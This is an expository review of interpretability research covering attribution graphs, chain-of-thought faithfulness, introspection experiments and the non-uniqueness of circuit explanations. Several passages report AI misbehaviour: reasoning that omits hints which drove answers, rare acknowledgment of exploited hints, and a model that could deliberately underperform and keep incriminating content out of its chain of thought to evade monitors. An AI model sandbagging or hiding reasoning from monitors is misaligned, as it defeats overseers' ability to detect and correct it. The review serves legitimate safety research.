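Transcoder features may not be the best description of how a language model adds. In a joint review by Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that language models place numbers along a spiral and add them by something like rotation. Transcoder graphs of the same task don't recover the spiral, because transcoders learn to preserve information rather than geometry and can break a smooth curve into many separate features. The two accounts may be compatible, and Ameisen and colleagues see their features as coarse and fine versions of the spiral method. But a reader who had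 only the graph would describe addition as a set of memorised cases and miss the pattern that connects them.

The review also compares a graph to an execution trace, a record of the steps a program took on one run. A graph can show how the model added 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly give a rule for adding *x* and *y*. Ameisen and colleagues came closer to a rule by examining the weights between all the features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, and most of those connections made sense. Outside such a narrow subject, weights are much harder to interpret, partly because many of them have no effect, since they connect features that are never active together.

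### How often does tracing work?

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as insight, and the cases they published are the successes. They say that even in those cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Other figures measure how much of the computation the transcoder captures. For a small 18-layer model, the full replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder rebuilt MLP outputs less accurately for Haiku, the model that people actually used, with an average error of about 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the small model.

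Errors matter more if they interrupt an important path. Suppose that, in the made-up example above, half of the input to "Texas" comes from another error term. Then 1/12 of the input to "Austin" comes directly from an error, and another 1/6 comes from an error through "Texas". The remaining three-quarters can be traced back to the words in the prompt. The researchers call this share the replacement score, and it was 0.61 for one representative graph of the small model. The same graph had a higher completeness score, 0.80, because completeness counts each explained step even if the path traced back from it ends at an error.

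Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, but the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

Because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, they also leave out why the model attended to one word rather than another. Take a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". When Haiku chose (B) 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer to the letter B on the correct option and left out how the model identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as essentially useless in many cases of this kind.

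Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active unless something familiar, such as a famous name, suppresses them. To explain why the model made something up, a researcher may need to know why those features were inactive, but has to guess that they are relevant before adding them to the graph.

This work takes skilled labour. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, with more time needed for follow-up tests. Anthropic says it takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, while modern models may write thousands of words before they answer. Low coverage also makes the method less reassuring as a safety check. Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that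 a model is safe, because their method could easily have missed one.

### Does the graph explain the wrong model?

Šekrst and Geld object that an attribution graph explains the substitute, and applies to the original only if the substitute is faithful to it. They compare the substitute to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse that stands in for a human patient. Two mechanisms can give the same outputs in every test and still work differently, so matching outputs can't establish that the transcoder's readable parts correspond to anything in the original.

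In at least one case, a graph based on cross-layer transcoders seems to differ from the original model's computation. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, a graph based on separate transcoders for each layer had a chain of seven steps, all made of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is wrong about the computation if the original model reinforces the idea of Copenhagen layer by layer.

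The main reply is that the experimenters used the transcoder's features to intervene on the original model, Haiku, and Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". If the substitute had been badly wrong about the role of Texas, Haiku's answer would probably not have changed as predicted. Šekrst and Geld accept this but conclude that the interventions only reduce the problem, because the experimenters still use the transcoder's features to choose what to change.

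The details of the experiments support that conclusion. The researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects on features before that layer will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. They also keep attention patterns fixed during the intervention, so the original model isn't running quite normally.

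They did test the graphs more systematically on the small model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off in the original (1 would mean identical orderings). Changes to the substitute and the original had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A short causal claim, such as "this group of features promotes naming a capital", is therefore better supported than a long chain of claims.

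Researchers could also answer the objection about substitutes by building graphs from the original model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that transcoders did much better than neurons on their measures, but Arora and colleagues later found that neurons are as sparse as SAE features, which makes using neurons more attractive. Researchers would still have to explain the neurons in words.

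### What has changed since 2025

Other groups have reproduced the main Dallas result. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software for making attribution graphs, and used it on Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller model from Google. They found a Texas group and a California group, multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California ones to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303. Next was "San" at 0.112, perhaps the start of "San Francisco", a California city that isn't the capital. The switch to the California capital was therefore not entirely clean, and it took a strong intervention.

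The replication is stronger evidence than a second run on Haiku would be, because it used a different model and a newly trained transcoder. Two of its four main researchers had also worked on the original papers, but the five-organisation review reports independent versions of the method from EleutherAI and Goodfire. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Many features made sense, such as one that promotes larger numbers when the first year ends in a number close to 11. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. A description that included only the sensible features would make the model look more logical than it is.

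The review's experiments on GPT-2 confirmed that cross-layer transcoders generally do better than single-layer ones, though not dramatically. Further training brought one replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but it didn't make the model's computation easier to trace, as the replacement score fell slightly from 0.723 to 0.705. A more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still reports that a full replacement model's top prediction matches the original's about 50% of the time.

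Researchers have made more progress on explaining attention. A model computes attention by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one. In the Aunt Sally example, an explanation would need to identify which parts of the query matched which parts of the key. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. Because the method involves pairs of features, the number of possible contributions grows with the square of the number of features, which can make the graphs even harder to read. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small number of interpretable components in queries and keys, and finds that attention is high when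 the matching components line up.

People still turn graphs into short accounts largely by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping features automatically to reduce the work of labelling supernodes. Hanna and colleagues' software can handle models with up to 14 billion parameters, but they still describe labelling and grouping as highly manual. They also say that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs from many prompts into one coherent account of how a model does a task.

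## Can a language model explain its own answers?

Tracing how a model handles one short prompt can take a skilled researcher hours, but anyone can ask a chatbot to explain its answer and get a fluent reply within seconds. That reply can misdescribe the computation. Claude Haiku 3.5's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 included a carried 1, but the model's attribution graph did not.

Language models produce three kinds of text about their own processing. A requested explanation comes after the answer, so it can't have helped produce that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and is part of the model's input for the rest of the text, so it can be one of the answer's causes. An introspective report describes the model's current internal state, such as whether a certain concept is active.

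### One more run of the model

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the explanations models give of their own answers aren't explanations at all. When someone asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts one token after another, just as it did for the answer. A real explanation of how it produced the answer would have to draw on facts about that process, such as the weights or activations involved. If the model has no access to those facts, its explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but in Sarkar's view it doesn't ground the explanation in the process.

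He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they seem to explain. They can still help users think critically about an answer, but he wants chatbots to warn that they cannot explain their own behaviour. In one of his examples, New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had invented for them were real, and it said they were.

The argument depends on its condition, which seems mostly true for the weights and the training data. The model uses its weights at every step, but no step gives it those weights as something to describe. Activations are different, because a model writing an explanation can draw, through its attention layers, on activations it computed for the question and the answer. They are available even in a new run, since the same model computes the same activations for the same preceding text, apart from tiny rounding differences. Some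 information is lost, because the final layer's results reach later tokens only through the word the model chose. But an intermediate result such as "Texas" could in principle be used in an explanation, and experiments can test whether this happens.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude to read a sentence and give the word that came to mind, but forced its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn he asked whether it had meant to say that, and the model typically called the word an accident. He then repeated the conversation, but added a direction for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 became less likely to call the word an accident. The text was the same in both conversations, so the difference must have come from the earlier activations. Adding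 the direction after the forced reply had no similar effect.

Later tokens can therefore draw on earlier internal states. In the same replies, however, the model made up reasons why "bread" had come to mind. A user who saw only the reply couldn't have told which parts depended on the model's activations and which were invented.

### Do the explanations help anyone predict the model?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested requested explanations by their usefulness to an observer. They gave 18 models two-way questions based mostly on real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five predictor models then had to guess how the same model would answer about a similar case that differed in one or two details. They guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share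 of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 0.3. The models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped the predictors less, even when those models were stronger. A model's explanation of its own answer therefore seems to contain information that another model's plausible justification lacks.

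This is good evidence that requested explanations are sometimes informative, but weaker evidence that they describe the computation that produced the answer. An explanation that correctly names the patient's age as decisive helps the predictors no matter how the model got from the age to the diagnosis. The explanation may also draw on information about the model's general habits rather than on the activations behind this particular answer.

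In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong when given the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. On questions about people's income, such failures were about 1.4 times as likely when a person's education had changed, but no more likely when sex, race or age had. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggle to put the most relevant factors into words, and are not mainly trying to hide a social bias.

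### What the chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought is more likely to describe the process that produced an answer, because it is part of that process. A model that writes "Dallas is in Texas" can use that sentence when it names the state's capital. But the model also does a lot of computation between tokens, and none of it has to appear in the text. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues truncated the written reasoning of Claude models, paraphrased it and added mistakes to it. The final answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

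Researchers test whether a model's explanation omits a cause of its answer by planting one themselves. According to Young, Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by biasing the prompt, for example by arranging the answers to the worked examples in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the bias.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint that influenced its answer. According to Young's summary, the researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so a detailed chain of thought isn't necessarily more complete.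 When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young used the same types of hint with 498 questions and 12 open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 again. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. So the low figures from 2025 are not typical of every reasoning model. Using keyword counts, Young also found acknowledgment of the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer text only about 28.6% of the time. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence but suppress it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

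All these rates depend on who or what judges whether a text acknowledges a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rates depend even more on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, while solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

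*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. Suppose the right answer is C, a hint suggests B, and the model writes a faulty calculation that ends in B. If correcting the calculation would change the answer to C, the written steps caused the answer. The text then accurately describes how the model got from the calculation to B, but omits why the calculation went wrong. Counting mentions can also make reasoning look more faithful than it is, since a model may mention a hint that did not influence its reasoning. Hint tests are therefore better at showing that an account is incomplete than at showing that the steps it contains are false.

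In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra that the model had lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that observers were less able to detect what it was doing from its chain of thought. OpenAI called the decrease "substantial" in the model card, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in seemingly unrelated text. Most of these findings come from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection.

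Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, in which activations can pass through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about later models that might take the design further. A model that does more of its work between tokens has to write less of it down.

### Can a model notice a planted concept?

Lindsey also tested introspective reports, again by planting the state that the model had to describe. For each of 50 words, he recorded Claude's activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average activation for other words, which gave a direction for that concept. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations. On some trials he added one of these directions to the activations, and he asked the model whether it detected an injected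 thought and what it was about.

To succeed, the model had to report the injection before writing the concept's name, and then name the right concept. If it had written the name first, it could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, so a false-alarm rate above about 3% is unlikely. Many of the failures were plain denials. For instance, when "ocean" was injected, one reply denied detecting anything and continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

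It is less surprising that the model names the concept, because steering it towards "bread" makes it more likely to write "bread" anyway. The yes that comes first is harder to explain. Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model agree with whatever it reads by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The rate of yes answers didn't rise. He also tested whether the model says yes because that lets it bring up the word. He invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and it still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

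The result depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without describing the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. He warns that the replies contain many unverified details, such as how the injected thought felt.

### An alarm without a description

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm, though there were only 30 and 50 trials without an injection. They named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% and 12.9% of the time.

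Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partly recognised the concept, their mistakes should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess the concept.

Their controls also show that the effect is fragile. At many layers, the models were just as likely to say that a thought had been injected into a different model as into themselves. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen answered yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked about its own state, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of its yes answers.

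Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism inside Gemma3-27B, another open model. They found "gate" features that promote the answer "no" by default. Earlier features respond to many different injected directions and suppress these gates, which allows the model to say "yes". The model names the concept through largely separate processing in later layers, which fits the pattern of models correctly detecting an injection but naming the wrong concept.

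Training determines whether a model can detect an injection. Before its chat training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The ability appeared with preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Chat training also seems to suppress the ability. When the researchers removed the direction that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that nothing has happened inside it.

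Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Latent Introspection*, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model denied that a concept had been injected. After they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. They also think the model can partly identify the concept, because its responses carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected, out of a possible 3.17 or so. Lederman and Mahowald aren't convinced, because steering a model towards a concept makes it more likely to name that concept whether or not it has recognised it.

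### Unusual inputs and unusual activations

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so correct answers can't show which one the model detects. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged.

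Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often labelled these trials as injections too. The mistake was understandable, because the models had no option for reporting a manipulated prompt. Even with that option added, Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. The researchers couldn't run the test on Claude, since only Anthropic can change its activations in this way. They claim only that success in the original experiment doesn't establish that a model can introspect, not that these models can't.

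They also retested a method by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model learns from examples to predict labels derived from its own activations. A simple classifier did at least as well using only the stored numbers for the input words, before any layer had processed them. When the labels no longer matched the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label. A correct statement about an internal state may therefore come entirely from the text, as it may when a verbalizer answers questions about an activation by recovering the prompt.

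Injection experiments avoid that problem, since the prompt doesn't contain the injected concept. But Singh and colleagues note that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It would often be right, without representing its own states in any richer sense. For someone who wants to know what is in an activation, whether the model has that richer representation matters less than how much information its report contains. Most of the evidence so far suggests that models are better at detecting that their activations were altered than at describing what was injected.

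### Training a model to explain itself

If accurate explanations don't come naturally, training might produce them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used interpretability experiments to supply the right answers. For example, they added a hint to a multiple-choice question and removed it again to see whether Qwen3-8B's answer changed. They then trained a copy of Qwen to predict the result. In another task, the copy had to predict what would happen to Qwen's output if they replaced some of its activations with those from a different prompt. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to make the same predictions about Qwen. These are the percentages of fully correct predictions:

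| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 64.0 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9 | 5.0 |

Training greatly improved the predictions. The untrained model predicted a change for only 8.6% of the questions with hints, although the answer changed for about half. The trained copy of Qwen also did much better than Llama, which suggests a model has some advantage in explaining itself.

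The advantage may come from similarity, which is greatest when a model explains itself. On a third task, describing what activates SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B, that model scored 76.2 out of 100 against reference labels. Two close relatives, an earlier Llama and a version trained for chat, scored 77.0 and 77.1, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. An explainer therefore doesn't need to be the same model, but it helps if its activations are organised in a similar way. According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues similarly found that models are best at predicting the behaviour of models like themselves.

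A copy of Qwen can also predict the effect of a hint without examining how Qwen uses the hint. The copy could work out what it would answer with and without the hint, then report whether the answers differ.

According to Lindsey, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. When choosing between flats, for example, a model might give size twice as much weight as price. The models then reported these weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved the reports. The weights were not in the prompt, so the models must have drawn on what they had learned. But Plunkett and colleagues accept that the reports may reflect stored knowledge about how the model tends to choose, rather than observation of a choice as it happens.

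## Is there always one correct description, and are there words for it?

Two conflicting descriptions of a network might both pass the same tests of prediction, recovery and intervention. Those tests would then give no reason to prefer either one. Researchers have looked for such cases in networks small enough to check almost exhaustively.

### One small network, thousands of explanations

Suppose a network has to output 1 if exactly one of two switches, A and B, is on, a task called XOR. It computes two numbers, 2A + B and A + 2B, and outputs the size of the difference between them.

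| Switch A | Switch B | First number | Second number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Here are three ways to put this calculation into words, all of which fit every row:

| What the first number means | What the second number means | Rule for the output |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5: at least one switch is on | Above 2.5: both are on | At least one, but not both |
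| Above 2.5: both switches are on | Above 0.5: at least one is on | At least one, but not both |
| Above 1.5: A is on | Above 1.5: B is on | A and B differ |

Interventions can rule some descriptions out. Suppose both switches are on and an experimenter lowers the first number from 3 to 2. If that number only recorded whether A is on, the output would stay at 0, because 2 is still above 1.5. Instead, it rises to 1. Similar interventions count against the other two descriptions.

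In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version of this exercise. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the task alone. They tried every possible part and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit the neurons' values. Each circuit had 535.8 readings on average, for a total of about 45,500.

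They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each way of matching an algorithm to the neurons with interventions, replacing neurons' values with their values from another input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. 159 matches passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

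No network had exactly one circuit reading, and the number of explanations grew with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700.

These counts include cases where the same algorithm fits different sets of neurons, a difference that may not matter to someone who only wants the algorithm in words. The counts may also be a poor guide to language models. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model has to perform far more than four tasks with its neurons. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem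 disappears in large models has to show why.

### When the translation does the work

Matching an algorithm to single neurons is often too strict, since a concept may be spread over many of them. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, φ, which converts a whole activation into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for a step of the algorithm. To test the match, they convert the activations from two inputs, swap the numbers for that step and convert the result back:

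*h*′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(*h*₁), φ(*h*₂)))

The network then continues from *h*′. The test succeeds if its output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, which include rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit the test is trivial, because any network can be matched to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output. Roughly, a complicated enough map can then compute the input from its activation, run the algorithm itself and return an activation that leads to the required output.

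They showed that this can happen in practice with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The untrained models couldn't do the task, but with a powerful enough map they passed 100% of the intervention tests.

The theorem doesn't cover text, but it is a reason to be careful with activation verbalizers. A language model trained to describe activations is a far more powerful map than a rotation, so it can also perform computations that the target model didn't. This may have happened when verbalizers answered questions about invented people whom only the verbalizers had learned about.

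Linear maps avoid the problem but may miss information that a network stores in other forms. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Their results still suggest that simplicity is informative, because simpler maps became enough for a perfect match as the language models trained. If a simple map works only after training, the match probably depends partly on what the model learned.

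### Does it matter if there are several?

Two different descriptions can both be true if they describe the same process at different levels of detail. For example, "The model worked out that Dallas is in Texas" and a list of the features involved could both be correct. This doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail.

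They also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. However, two explanations of a network may agree on every intervention anyone has tried and disagree on the next one, so someone who relies on one of them in a new situation needs to know which is right.

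Preferring simpler explanations can narrow the choice. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes a broader framework of explanatory virtues for judging this kind of research. But in the XOR experiments, simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different one because it uses one more neuron. They see more promise in stricter causal tests, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify any omissions.

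The experiments produced too many candidate descriptions, so they don't support the claim that networks have no true descriptions. They do count against concluding that a network works in a certain way just because one account of it passed the tests. The same caution applies when sparse autoencoders find different features in the same model.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

A network with 30 removable parts has 2³⁰ possible circuits, about a billion. With 300 parts there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for anyone to try. Researchers would need a method that finds the right circuit without checking most of the others.

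Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, whom Méloux and colleagues cite, proved that many versions of this search are intractable. This means that no method can solve them for every network in a reasonable time, assuming that a large class of problems is as hard as computer scientists believe. Many versions stay hard even when an approximate answer is enough, though some more modest ones can be solved efficiently.

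These are worst-case results, so they apply to methods that have to work on every network, including ones designed to be difficult. They don't show that trained networks are among the difficult ones. Planning the shortest route through many cities is hard in the same sense, but delivery companies find good routes every day. The proofs also don't show that a network has no simple circuit, or that a known circuit is hard to test on a chosen set of inputs.

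Researchers can also aim for guarantees on a narrower problem. For example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. The hardness results make it unlikely that a general method could always find the smallest circuit in a large network. If a search finds no circuit for some dangerous behaviour, the circuit may still exist.

### How much fits into 500 tokens?

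Even a perfect search must express its result in a text of limited length. Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6, bits, so a 500-token description conveys at most about 8,300 bits. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits.

There are therefore far more possible activations than descriptions, and many activations must share a description. No reader, human or machine, could always recover the exact numbers from the description alone. That would take at least 3,946 tokens, even if they were used as a code instead of as English. Readable English carries much less information per token. If it carries 4 bits per token, 500 tokens can hold at most 2,000 bits.

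The calculation has a loophole, because a model's input determines its activations. If a description just quoted a short prompt, anyone with the model could recover the activation almost exactly by running the model on that prompt again. Judged only by recovery, the description would be a perfect translation, but it would explain nothing about what the model did with the prompt.

A summary can leave out most of the 65,536 bits and still be useful. Picking out one of the fifty US states takes less than 6 bits, but knowing that a model had identified Texas was enough for researchers to predict what would happen when they swapped in California. The remaining bits may record details that have no effect on the answer.

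Even recovering most of the variation takes fewer bits than one might expect. Suppose all 4,096 numbers vary independently and by the same amount, each following a bell curve. By a standard result in information theory, the fewest bits that can achieve a given FVE are

(4,096 ÷ 2) × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − FVE))

For an FVE of 0.75, this gives 4,096 bits, or one for each number. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which lowers the requirement further. The limit on length therefore rules out translating every activation exactly, but not the scores that natural language autoencoders reach.

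### New words for machine concepts

Smolensky thought that everyday concepts fit a network only approximately. A longer description can improve the fit, and so can inventing words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and machines have different concepts, and that a shared language needs new words for some of them. A good new word has to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey precise information.

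The researchers added a new token to a language model's vocabulary. Every word in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, which the model uses when it reads the word. They trained only the new token's list and left the rest of the model unchanged. Putting one such token in a prompt let them control the length of the model's answers. Another new token made the answers more varied when they asked the same question repeatedly.

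This shows that a model can learn a new word without relearning anything else. It is weaker evidence that existing words are inadequate, because "length" and "variety" are ordinary English. The new tokens may have worked better than ordinary instructions because training tuned them to produce the right behaviour, not because they expressed a concept that English has no word for.

People would also have to learn what a word for an unfamiliar concept means. The model gets the meaning as a list of numbers, but a person has to work it out from examples or a definition. If ordinary English can define the concept well enough, the new word is only an abbreviation. If it can't, people might still learn the word from many examples, as wine tasters learn terms for flavours, but it will mean little to anyone without that training.

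### Beliefs and desires instead of features

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that researchers describe AI systems in words that people already apply to one another. For example, we explain someone's behaviour by saying that she believes the shop is open and wants some milk. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, because each combines an attitude, such as belief or desire, with a proposition, such as "the shop is open".

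Chalmers challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system. It would take facts about an AI system's algorithm, and perhaps its environment, and list as many of the system's current attitudes as possible. A more ambitious version would also record the mechanism responsible for each attitude. For humans, we have only piecemeal methods, based mostly on behaviour and occasionally on known links with brain states. Chalmers thinks researchers have a head start with AI systems, but he calls the programme highly nontrivial.

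Most methods find concepts rather than propositions. Active features for "dog", "bites" and "man" don't show who bites whom, but a thought log would have to record that.

The log would also have to identify the model's attitude. A model that represents "this is a test" might believe it, suspect it, or only be reading a story in which it is true. As the debate over Claude's awareness of being tested showed, an intervention can establish that a state affects behaviour without settling whether to call it a belief. Two identical internal states might also be about different things in different surroundings, in which case nobody could complete the log from the activations alone.

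A log could also grow without end. Someone who believes that a room contains three chairs presumably also believes that it contains fewer than four, fewer than five and so on. A useful log would have to leave out most of these beliefs, and which ones it kept would depend on what its readers wanted to know.

A big advantage of descriptions in terms of beliefs and desires, though, is that they can stay the same when the mechanism changes. One description might therefore apply to many prompts, which an attribution graph doesn't. But predictions from the log would have to be correct in new situations, or the words "believes" and "wants" would add nothing to a description of the features.

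### What a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked how much of a model's internal activity the model itself could put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the J-lens, which finds the internal directions that make each token more likely.

The lens has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, which is enough to build practically any activation if all of them can be combined. The researchers therefore allowed only a few at a time. They approximated an activation *h* as

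*h* ≈ *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*ₖ*v*ₖ

where the *v*s are token directions, the *c*s are their strengths, none of them negative, and *k* is usually at most 25. They call the set of activations that can be built in this way the J-space. The part of an ordinary activation that the formula captures is its J-space component.

That component is small. In the middle layers, about 25 token directions were typically active at once, and they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions would. Related words tend to appear together, so the 25 directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any one time.

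To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, the researchers recorded the model's activations for various concepts and split each into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. They then asked the model to think of, for example, a sport and name it, and swapped the activation for its choice with one for a different sport. The new sport was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time when they swapped only the J-space component, and 5% of the time when they swapped only the remainder, scaled to the same size.

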